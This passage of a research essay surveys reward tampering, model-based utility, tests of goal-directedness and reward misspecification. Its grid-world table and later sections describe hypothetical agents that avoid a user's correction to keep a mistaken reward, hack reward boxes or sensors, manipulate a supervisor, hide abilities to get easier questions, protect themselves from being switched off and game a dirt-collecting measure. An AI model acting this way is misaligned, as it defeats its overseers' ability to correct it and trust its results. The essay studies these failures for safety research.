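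Let *R*(*S*; θ) be the reward for state *S* under a reward function with settings θ. An ordinary reward maximiser tries to maximise Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; θₜ), where θₜ is the settings in force at future time *t*, so it can gain by changing the settings. An agent can instead maximise Σ *R*(*S*ₜ; θₖ), where *k* is the present. This agent predicts future states and scores them all with its current reward function. Its next action cannot affect θₖ, because those settings are already in place.

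*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the same idea, credited there to Daniel Dewey, using a box that issues rewards. An agent that tries to get a high output from the box has a reason to hack it. If the agent instead uses the current box to score the outcomes it expects from its plans, a plan to hack the box gets no credit for the fake rewards that would follow.

Everitt and colleagues test several designs in a small grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward settings to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the settings between −1 and +1.

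| How the agent chooses | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets both to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present reward function, and expects any change to alter its later choices | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function, and plans as if no change would alter its later choices | Passes the user, leaves the tiles alone, and collects diamonds |
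| Treats the user's correction as evidence about what the user wants | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Uses the reward function it would have had if it had gone to the user and stayed there | Collects diamonds |

The agent that collects only rocks has no motive to give itself a more generous reward function. But it has a motive to keep its mistaken one, because it predicts that it would stop collecting rocks after a correction. The next agent in the table avoids this problem by ignoring how a correction would change its behavior. It neither seeks nor resists the correction, and it passes the user because it has no reason to take a detour. It also wouldn't protect its reward function from an accident or a hacker.

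Agents that try to learn what the user wants can plan for a correction in advance, but their motive to learn more could lead them to interrogate the user by force. They may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative if the designer has wrongly described how people's instructions relate to their wishes. The last agent in the table could ignore a real correction because the user would not have made it in the imagined history.

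The guarantees for agents that use their current reward functions also require the reward function to affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the reward function, the agent might change it to persuade them that the agent is cooperative. Even if all the assumptions hold, these designs do nothing to make the reward function good.

### Utility computed from a world model

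An agent that doesn't modify its reward function may still feed it false information. If the reward depends on how many diamonds the camera shows, the agent could tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. Everitt and Hutter consider this harder to prevent than corruption of the reward function, because observations come earlier in the causal chain from the world to the reward.

One solution to tampering is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of observations and actions. Everitt and colleagues note that such a reward function could reward one exact series of actions and nothing else. This would prevent tampering, but a designer who knew the right actions could program them directly.

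Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the agent should first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the state of the world in that model. For example, he cares whether his dogs are happy, and when they are out of sight he believes they are resting in the kitchen. A film of happy dogs would change what he sees but not his estimate of how his own dogs are.

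In his mathematical example, the environment has three on-off variables, and the agent can observe two of them. The agent gets a utility of 1 when its action matches the hidden variable and 0 when it doesn't. The three variables follow a regular pattern, with a 1% chance of a random break at each step. The agent can therefore work out the hidden variable from the other two as long as it keeps watching them. If it is 90% sure of the hidden variable's value, its expected utility is 0.9.

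The agent can also overwrite its own observations, but then it would miss any breaks in the pattern. Its estimate would drift towards even odds, and its expected utility towards 0.5. Hibbard proves that this agent does not overwrite its observations, but concedes that he has shown this only for examples, not for a broad class of agents. In a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from continuing to observe, so it would no longer have this reason to avoid delusion.

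Hibbard's agent evaluates its plans differently from the agent that wants inner peace, so it has a different kind of preferences, even though its model is also an internal state. Suppose the vacuum robot could write "both clean" in its record without cleaning B. A robot that values the record itself would do so, but a robot that scores its present model's prediction of the floor would not, because the model predicts that B will stay dirty whatever is written in the record. This second robot has preferences about environmental states, as far as its model can represent them.

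This solution depends on a good model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent without one would fail in much simpler ways, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Even an accurate model can be hard for the utility function to interpret. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90% confidence in one state as (0.9, 0.1) and is later replaced by one that represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would reward the opposite of what its designer intended.

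The designer also has to specify what the agent should value before it has learned its model. Hibbard suggests using descriptions that the agent can later match to things in its model, such as a named person's health. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this can be made reliable for human values, because they think the agent will exploit whatever it is told to value. An agent that is only fairly good at recognising people might settle for something that resembles them. Even one that recognises them perfectly might give them a drug that makes them want only the drug, since that desire is easy to satisfy.

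### Preferences about the decision rule

A utility function can also score one of the four maps. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* calls agents with such preferences structural, and calls agents that value states, observations or actions consequential. A structural agent directly controls only one map, *decide*, which is its own decision rule, so the essay focuses on agents that value having a particular decision rule.

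An agent that seeks a supervisor's approval can be consequential or structural. The consequential version takes whatever action will win the most approval, which might be to persuade the supervisor that the agent is conscious and deserves a high rating. The structural version follows the decision rule that the supervisor would approve of most. A rule that includes openly manipulating the supervisor would get a low rating, so this agent has no reason to adopt it, but it might still adopt a rule that only looks safe.

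How the agent chooses actions also matters. If it values having a certain rule but picks actions for their long-term consequences, it could rewrite its own code and take over the world to keep the rule in place. The structural agent avoids this because it acts on its rule without trying to bring the rule about or defend it.

Paul Christiano's proposal for "act-based" agents also tries to keep an agent from pursuing distant outcomes. These agents satisfy their users' short-term preferences about what to do. In his chess example, a player might think that castling looks best, want to keep a bishop, want to win the game, want people to respect the team that built the machine, or want a fulfilling life. An act-based agent serves the preferences near the start of this list. Even a fairly weak one might avoid disaster, because it is probably easy to learn that people don't want it to kill anyone.

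*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* objects that all the preferences on Christiano's list are about consequences and differ only in their time limits, and that an agent with a short time limit would still seize power if it could do so fast enough. This is persuasive for an agent that wants to keep the bishop, but less so for one that plays whichever move the user would now judge best, because changing the user's mind afterwards would not make the move score higher. The objection applies again if the agent is trying to cause a high rating after the move. Act-based agents, like Dewey's, therefore need to judge actions by the preferences people have now.

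The essay also raises several problems for its own proposal. A rule may do well on some inputs and badly on others, so scoring it usually requires an assumption about which inputs the agent will receive. But people ask a capable system harder questions, so an agent that took this into account could improve its score by hiding its abilities to get only easy ones. Structural agents may also need to care only about the present episode, and nobody knows whether that would be enough to make them safe.

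Training raises a further difficulty, because rewarding a system for following a rule that wins approval looks exactly like rewarding it for creating situations in which its actions win approval. The kind of agent that results depends on which solutions the training process tends to find. Likewise, ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a system will value the reward signal. The essay suggests rewarding systems for how they reason as well as for what they do, but this would require much better tools for inspecting them.

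### Agents inside their environments

All of this assumes a boundary between the agent and its environment. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the assumption with Alexei, who plays a video game that he observes only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. They contrast him with Emmy, who, like every real machine, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and modify herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

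Even the idea of choosing an action becomes less clear for an agent that can reason about its own program. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would leave it with more money than taking the $10. If it finds a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

If there were a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", the agent would find it and take the $5. That would make the statement true, because in logic any "if" statement about something that does not happen counts as true. The agent's logic can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement must then be provable, so given enough time to search, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

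A taxi that compares two routes avoids this problem because it does not try to prove which route it will take. The problem matters more for structural agents, which are supposed to reason about their own decision rules. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* leaves out of its basic model any influence that an agent's rule might have through other people's predictions or through copies of the agent, and does not settle how to include it.

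The essay also accepts that the boundary is part of an agent's model and not of the world. It notes that people kept acting after they learned that they were made of atoms, so an artificial agent might cope with the same discovery, but its preferences might change. If it came to think of itself as the whole universe, its preferences about its own rule would become preferences about the state of the environment. It might also come to see becoming a different kind of agent as one of its available actions.

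The differences between the four kinds of preference are still real, because an engineer can check whether a program scores its sensor readings or its predictions about the floor. But the sensor, memory, motor and power supply are all physical objects. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents depend on their environments for resources and that their environments can damage them, so an agent that takes this into account will act to protect itself. Even an agent that values only its own peace of mind can therefore have reasons to interfere with the outside world, since people can switch off the hardware it runs on.

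## How to tell whether a system has preferences

Anyone who can read the vacuum robot's program can see whether it contains a scoring rule. Nobody can read an animal's brain or a large neural network that easily, so people usually have to infer preferences from behaviour. Researchers disagree about how far behaviour can establish whether a system has preferences.

### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to the system's parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we work out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were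 true. The intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict a chess computer's moves. A player who leaves her queen undefended can expect to lose it, even if she knows nothing about the program.

Dennett thinks that to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in many situations.

By this standard a thermostat has a few very simple beliefs and one desire. Dennett accepted that but pointed out that the same device with different connections could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it makes its "belief" a belief about temperature. He thought that richer connections to the world would gradually fix what a system's beliefs are about, with no sharp line. The intentional stance can also mislead us about thermostats. If an electrician replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat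 will keep switching it on in the cold, whereas a device that wanted a warm room and understood the change would stop doing so.

The philosopher Ned Block described a harder case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. Their machine finds a stored conversation that begins with what it and a judge have typed so far, then types the next line of that conversation. The judge could not tell the machine from a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

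Suppose the table gives the same answers as a thinker who hates flying. We can predict the table's answers about holidays by attributing this dislike to it, and we will be right as often as we are about the thinker. Both dislike flying by Dennett's criterion, but only the thinker does in the narrow sense of preference, because nothing in the table ranks a flight below a train journey.

A common reply is that such a table, like the ones for chess and driving, would be too big to exist, so any real machine that talks this well must use a more compact mechanism to produce its answers. This is a good reply to the worry that a real machine might be a table, but it does not refute Block's point that behaviour does not logically determine what produces it. It also does not show that the more compact mechanism contains a ranking of outcomes.

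### Why every policy maximises something

All behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function, so checking whether a system's behaviour does this cannot tell us whether the system has preferences.

To see why, take any system that follows a deterministic policy π, which gives an action π(*h*) for every history *h* of what the system has perceived and done so far. Now define a utility function over complete histories:

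*U* = 1 if every action in the history is the one that π gives at that point, and *U* = 0 otherwise.

If the system follows π, its history has a utility of 1 whatever the environment does. Its expected utility is therefore 1, which is the highest value *U* can take, so π is optimal. This holds for any π, whether it is the policy of a chess champion or of a rock whose only "action" is to stay where it is. For systems that act at random, we can use a utility function that gives every history the same value, since every policy maximises it.

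Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this result to criticise a popular argument about advanced AI. The popular argument starts from coherence theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and concludes that highly capable systems will pursue goals in a way that could be dangerous. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs Shah's criticism roughly as follows:

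1. Any sequence of behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility.
2. So the fact that a creature maximises expected utility implies nothing about what it will do.
3. In particular, it does not imply that the creature is goal-directed, unless that word applies to all behaviour.
4. Not all behaviour is dangerous, so a notion of goal-directedness that did apply to all behaviour could not imply danger.

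Grace's example of harmless behaviour is a creature that twitches on the ground. The creature might want exactly those twitches in that order, which would make it a perfect maximiser.

Shah's argument is valid, and it is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the theorems alone. The essay *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts that the argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Most replies try to supply that connection by limiting which utility functions count.

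### Limiting the utility functions

The function *U* rewards a system for its own actions, so much of the trick fails if we allow only functions of the state of the world. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing that the owner will use the gym only in the evenings. The $6 membership is worse than the original $5 one. This cannot be optimal if the program's utility depends only on the owner's membership and money, and more of each is better. But if the program can value whole histories, it may have wanted that series of purchases.

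It is hard to say how strict the limit should be. If only the final state counted, a holiday in Paris would be irrational, because the traveller spends money to end up back where they started. A more reasonable rule lets a system score the state of the world at each step and add up the scores, as the designer of the vacuum robot does. But even this rule does not exclude the rock, which maximises any function that ranks its present position highest.

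The theorems also provide no reason for the limit, since they apply to preferences about anything. The reason has to come from elsewhere, such as how people build the system. Developers who grade a system on its results will give low marks to one that goes round in circles, so training tends to remove that behaviour. This is a good argument about systems trained that way, but it depends mostly on the training.

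Another reply is to allow only simple utility functions. Writing down *U* for a taxi would mean writing down its whole policy, including every turn it would make from every street. We can predict nearly all of those turns from a five-word goal, "Get to the station quickly". In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test, which compares how well a system's behaviour fits two hypotheses, that it is an agent with a goal and that it is "just a device".

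Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that if a system only ever makes one yes-or-no choice, its policy is so short that no goal could summarise it more briefly. If we consider only what a system actually does, we may also count lucky accidents as agents. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe.

Favouring the simplest explanation has a further weakness when agents make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that any behaviour consistent with wanting something and planning well for it is also consistent with wanting the opposite and choosing the worst possible plan for getting it. The two descriptions are about equally simple. Most people would dismiss the second because of what they already assume about how agents reason.

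### Preferences inside the system

In reply to Shah, Grace argues that coherence applies to combinations of behaviour and inner preferences, so a system that looks coherent from outside may still be incoherent inside. Her argument does not limit utility functions.

Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. The second car will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Likewise, the assistant program might want a gym membership, a better membership and more money, but weigh them differently in each comparison, rather than want that odd series of purchases. The program and its makers would then have a reason to make its weights consistent if they noticed the problem and could fix it. Grace thinks such corrections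 usually make a system more goal-directed, because it wastes less effort working against itself. Few corrections would turn it into a system that wants one exact series of twitches.

This claim is about probability rather than logic, so the triviality argument does not refute it. Grace admits that its strength is uncertain. People still make Allais's inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure on them cannot be very strong. She also assumes that the system has something like preferences to correct, and concedes that coherence arguments may not apply directly to a system that only tends to behave in certain ways. We therefore cannot use the argument to tell which systems have preferences.

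### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues propose a test that counts a system as an agent if it would have adopted a different policy had its actions affected the world differently.

In one example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese will try to go right.

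An experimenter now moves the cheese, so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse wants the cheese, it will start trying to go left. It should also change direction if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips 75% of the time. If the mouse keeps trying to go right in both cases, it was not going right to get the cheese.

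To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable with a second variable that represents its mechanism, meaning how the first variable depends on its causes. The mouse's decision rule is one mechanism, the slipperiness of the ice is another, and a third reflects the location of the cheese. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records which of the others change in response. Under certain assumptions, an algorithm can use the resulting diagram to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives they serve.

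The rock in the pipe fails this test because it would not change size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails, because if its heater were replaced with a cooler, it would still switch the device on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that the training process in reinforcement learning adapts, but the policy it produces generally does not adapt after training stops. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

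This is a strong test of whether behaviour occurs because of its effects, but not quite a test for preferences in the narrow sense. The longer vacuum program ranks outcomes, but if its world model is fixed and someone swaps the wires for "left" and "right", it will keep making plans that no longer work. It passes only if someone corrects the model, after which it finds new plans without further help. The three-line program has no model to correct, so someone would have to rewrite its rules.

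### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimising that function predicts its choices better than chance.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1.

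A mouse that wants cheese may be good or bad at getting it. To predict its behavior, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves each level of success, so that they assume nothing else about the mouse. These policies choose each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power β × (the action's expected utility). The number β represents competence. At zero the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it approaches the cheese more reliably.

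The next step is to find the β that best predicts the real mouse's behaviour. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, *e*^β must be four times *e*^(−β), so β is log 2, or about 0.69.

This policy assigns the mouse's actual choices an average log probability of 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing would give log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19.

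| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last row is deliberate, because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is no more likely to be doing so by accident than one that always finds it. Multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the score, because β shrinks to compensate. A system scores zero for any outcome it cannot influence.

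When the utility function is unknown, the measure uses whichever function in a chosen set predicts best. If the set included functions of the system's own actions, every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score, and the triviality argument would apply again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing functions of other variables, such as where the cheese ends up.

One test of the measure used a small grid world where an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff while the wind sometimes blows it off course. The more randomly the agent behaved, the lower it scored. Optimal agents also scored lower on the true goal when the goal area was larger, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. However, their score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because they always walked to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if they wanted only those.

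That result shows how behaviour can suggest a narrower goal than an agent really has. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect its target only through some intermediate variables, it scores at least as high on the measure for those variables as for the target. This helps an observer, because a system with plans for next week must also show signs of steering what happens tomorrow. But it also means that the measure cannot always distinguish a system's goals from its means of achieving them.

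The measure has practical limits too. Researchers must be able to run different policies in the system's environment, and the calculation may be infeasible in complicated environments. If they choose the wrong variables, they can miss a goal completely. The score also covers only the situations the system usually encounters, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them to different places.

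A thermostat can match the perfect mouse's score of 0.69 per decision if switching the heater on is the only way to warm a cold room and switching it off is the only way to avoid overheating a warm one. Kenton and colleagues' test excludes the same thermostat unless we include its designers as part of the system. I think the two results are compatible, because the thermostat reliably steers the temperature but doesn't do so by comparing the outcomes of switching the heater on and off.

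### Finding the agent first

These tests assume that someone has already identified the system and its possible actions. Biehl starts with a simulated universe where neither is labeled. In cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by fixed rules, small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. When two gliders collide and one emerges, we cannot tell which of the earlier gliders it is, if either, by looking for patterns separately at each moment. Unless we know this, we cannot attribute a series of actions to one glider and look for a goal behind them.

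Biehl therefore looks for patterns that extend through time as well as space. A pattern counts as an entity if, for every way of dividing it into parts, the probability of the whole is greater than the product of the parts' probabilities. Suppose a cell starts on or off with equal probability and then never changes. The pattern "on now and on at the next step" has a probability of 1/2. If its two parts were independent, the probability would be only 1/4, so the pattern counts as an entity. Two unconnected cells that are both on don't form an entity, because their joint probability is 1/4, the same as the product of their separate probabilities.

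In Biehl's thesis, roughly, an entity acts when the state of its surroundings leaves open what it will do next, and it perceives the differences in its surroundings that affect its own future. The thesis does not define goals, but Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo took a step towards doing so in 2022. According to MacDermott and colleagues, Biehl and Virgo proposed a definition of agency based on whether we can interpret a machine's internal state as beliefs about the hidden parts of a decision problem. This definition again depends on how a system can be interpreted, so meeting it does not by itself show that the system calculates with those beliefs.

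### From behaviour to a world model

The tests so far leave open whether a system that behaves like an agent must also contain a model of the world and a ranking of outcomes. A well-known 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proves, under strong assumptions, that a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible has a deterministic policy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that this is much less than the theorem's supposed result, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, because the policy might be to do the same thing in every state.

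Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe all of them, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities governing the environment don't change. The agent is given a goal, and the goal and the history so far determine its action. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

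Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who can query the agent's policy can then calculate an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If *P* is 0.3 and the agent is optimal for goals of depth 100, the estimate is within about 0.065 of the true value. At a depth of 10,000, it is within about 0.0065. An agent with a high failure rate must still contain an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals.

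In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets on how often the action leads to the chosen state. Suppose the agent has to try the action 100 times and can choose between two goals, reaching the state at most *r* times or reaching it more than *r* times. Its first move commits it to one of them. A good agent picks "more than *r*" when *r* is small and "at most *r*" when *r* is large. If the probability *P* of reaching the state is 0.3, an optimal agent switches when *r* reaches 30. The experimenter learns *P* from where the agent switches, without looking inside the agent.

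This does not work for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best. Agents with longer-term goals can also remain ignorant of rare events.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's assumptions. The experimenters still recovered a good model from them, and its average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that this is not guaranteed, because when an agent is not competent across the relevant goals, an incorrect model can fit its policy just as well as the correct one.

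Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and to environments they cannot fully observe. For random agents, δ has to be below one half, because an agent can always get at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing *P*. It can toss a coin to choose between the two bets and then pursue its choice as well as possible. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

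In the theorem, "contain" means only that the agent's policy encodes the model. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses it, for example to plan. A table copied from a general agent would answer every bet in the same way, so it also contains a world model in this sense. We also learn little about preferences from the theorem, because the experimenter supplies the goals, and an agent that can pursue any goal it is given may have none when nobody supplies one.

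Inverse reinforcement learning is the separate problem of working out an agent's goal from its behaviour. It uses the agent's policy and world model to recover the goal. Richens and colleagues describe it as complementary to their own work, which recovers the world model from the policy and the goal. Even when the world model is known, the goal is fully determined only if we know the agent's best policy in several environments.

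So inferring agent-like structure from agent-like behaviour is still only partly justified. The argument about the size of lookup tables makes it likely that a flexible system contains something much more compact than a list of responses. Richens and colleagues show that this must include information about the world if the system is flexible enough. No comparable theorem here shows that it must also include a ranking of outcomes, although a ranking would clearly be useful in a compact program that serves many goals.

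A more direct method is to look for the ranking and change it. Researchers do something similar with world models. They find a pattern in a neural network that seems to represent something, such as the position of the pieces in a board game, then alter it and check whether the network plays as if the position had changed. If altering a suspected ranking made a system pursue a new outcome by different means, that would be strong evidence that it had a preference in the narrow sense. MacDermott and colleagues agree that examining mechanisms could have advantages over their own measure, but in 2024 they considered such methods at an early stage.

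### Whether agency depends on the observer

Several of these verdicts depended on a choice. The thermostat passed Kenton and colleagues' test only with its designers included, and MacDermott and colleagues' scores depend on which variables we measure. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed, treat adapting to the environment as a condition of its own, and argue that each condition requires a commitment that nothing in the system settles:

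| Condition | What the observer has to choose |
|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | Whether a person's stick is part of the person, or whether an agent is a whole neural network or only its last few layers |
| It is the source of its actions | Which variables to include in the causal model |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful, since a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock |
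| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count as adapting |

Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one. They say their argument is purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work.

The point about adapting applies to Block's table, which will respond just as the thinker would if the world changes and the table's percepts reveal this. We can say that the table has adapted if we compare its actions before and after the change, or that nothing has changed if we treat the whole table as its policy, since the entries stay the same. But the thinker's responses to every possible history also form one fixed policy, so behaviour gives no reason to treat the two differently.

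Abel and colleagues are probably right that observers have to make these choices, but they go further and call the choices arbitrary. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but once we choose one, we can't also choose the answer. Some choices also suit a given purpose better than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest that we might pick frames by how well they predict or explain, as Dennett would. Some facts also don't depend on whether we call a system an agent. If we add the movement penalty to the longer vacuum program's stored rule, the vacuum will stop shuttling between clean squares, and any frame that predicts otherwise is wrong.

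A related objection in AI safety discussions is that agency is not a natural kind (a category that reflects how the world is divided rather than our interests). Its supporters compare agency to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. For Parfit, calling someone the same person as before is a useful summary of other facts, such as what they remember, and it can fail in unusual cases. "Agent" may likewise summarise many facts about how people make decisions, and these facts may not occur together in machines. The objectors worry that anyone who treats agency as a single thing will expect every capable system to become more like a perfect maximiser of expected utility.

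Critics reply that this standard for natural kinds is too strict. On a looser view associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, a category is legitimate if it is useful in our best science, as agency is in biology. They add that maximising expected utility is a theory of rationality, so its faults do not count against the concept of an agent. Others argue that evolution repeatedly produces creatures that sense, move and pursue things, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to build machines that do the same.

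The objection is most persuasive against arguments that infer one property from another because "agents" have both. It does not count against claims about the individual properties. To work out what a cleaning robot will do when its owner reaches for the off switch, we have to find out what the robot predicts and how it ranks the predicted outcomes. We can do both without deciding whether the robot is an agent.

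## When a wrongly stated goal does harm

A robot that predicts outcomes accurately but ranks them by the wrong standard will be good at getting the wrong result. The argument that this makes advanced machines dangerous has four premises:

1. Designers state objectives incompletely.
2. The system searches for ways to satisfy the objective as stated.
3. The search reaches outcomes that the designers did not foresee.
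4. A stronger search reaches worse ones.

Driving shows why it is hard to state an objective completely. In the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig point out that a car with the strict goal of safety would never leave the garage. So a designer has to weigh progress against the risk of injury, and also decide how much the car may annoy other drivers or shake up its passenger. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designer to someone drafting a contract, who also has to turn goals into terms that another party can act on. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, list three steps that can go wrong: people have to work out what they want, convey it to the system, and get the system to act on it correctly.

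An incomplete objective may do no harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. It reserves "reward hacking" for cases where optimising the stated reward worsens performance on the true objective. The other three premises are supposed to explain how a system gets from misspecification to reward hacking.

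### A robot paid for dirt

Suppose the designer of the two-square robot scores it by the amount of dirt it picks up, as in the earlier example from *Intelligent Agents*, and adds a fourth action, "dump". Each dirty square holds one unit of dirt. A suck picks up one unit, and a dump puts one back on the current square if the robot is carrying any. The robot lives for 1,000 steps and starts on A with both squares dirty. It can pick up at most two units more than it dumps, and only if it spends a step moving to B, so no plan can collect more than 500.

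We can compare the three-line reflex program with two planners that predict how much dirt each sequence of actions would collect. If sequences tie, the planners choose the one that collects dirt sooner, and if there is still a tie, they choose to move.

| Program | Dirt collected | Points for clean squares |
|---|---|---|
| Three-line reflex program | 2 | 1,998 |
| Planner that looks one step ahead | 2 | 1,998 |
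| Planner that looks two steps ahead | 500 | 1,499 |

The last column uses the original measure of one point per clean square per step. All three programs first clean A, move to B and clean it. The planner that looks one step ahead then assigns dumping a value of zero, because dumped dirt earns nothing until the robot sucks it up again. Every other action is also worth zero, so the planner shuttles between the squares just as the reflex program does. The planner that looks two steps ahead calculates that "dump, then suck" is worth one unit and everything else is worth nothing. It repeats that sequence from then on, so B is dirty half the time.

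The reflex program fails the second premise. Its designer's measure is as bad as the planners', but the program doesn't use it. The new action makes no difference because none of the program's rules involve it. The floor stays clean because the robot does so badly by the stated measure, scoring 2 units out of a possible 500. The planner that looks one step ahead does use the bad measure, but its search is too short to reach the outcome the designer failed to foresee.

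### Rules that come from a search

The reflex program was harmless partly because a person who wanted a clean floor wrote its rules. Suppose the designer lets a computer choose the rules instead. With four possible percepts and four actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 sets of rules for a robot without memory. The computer tries each set from all eight starting positions and keeps the one that collects the most dirt on average. This set wins, in a tie with its mirror image:

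| Percept | Action |
|---|---|
| On A, clean | Move right |
| On A, dirty | Suck |
| On B, clean | Dump |
| On B, dirty | Suck |

The agent averages 312.5 units, while the handwritten rules average one. It collects the full 500 from five of the starting positions. From the other three, it reaches B when B is clean and it has nothing to dump, then keeps trying to dump until the run ends.

The winner differs from the handwritten program in only one row. It is still a simple reflex agent, with no memory, predictions or scoring rule. But it dumps dirt, because the computer that chose its rules searched for ones that would satisfy the bad measure. The second premise is therefore true of the selection process but not of the robot. We can't rule out harm from a wrong objective just because a finished machine only follows rules; we also need to know how those rules were chosen.

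The same can happen even with a system that does not operate in a loop, such as a program that only turns a job application into a score. Korinek and Balwit imagine a developer who trains such a program to screen applicants and leaves race out of the data to avoid bias. The program learns to use names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, and reproduces the bias in past hiring.

A machine that searches still differs from one that a search produced. Suppose someone puts a plant pot on B. A planner whose world model covers plant pots might knock it over to get at the soil. The winning table has no row for plant pots and can only repeat the trick that worked in the trials, where the designer had a chance to see it. This limits the harm a small table can do, but it gives less reassurance about a neural network, which produces some response even in situations unlike any in its training.

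### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

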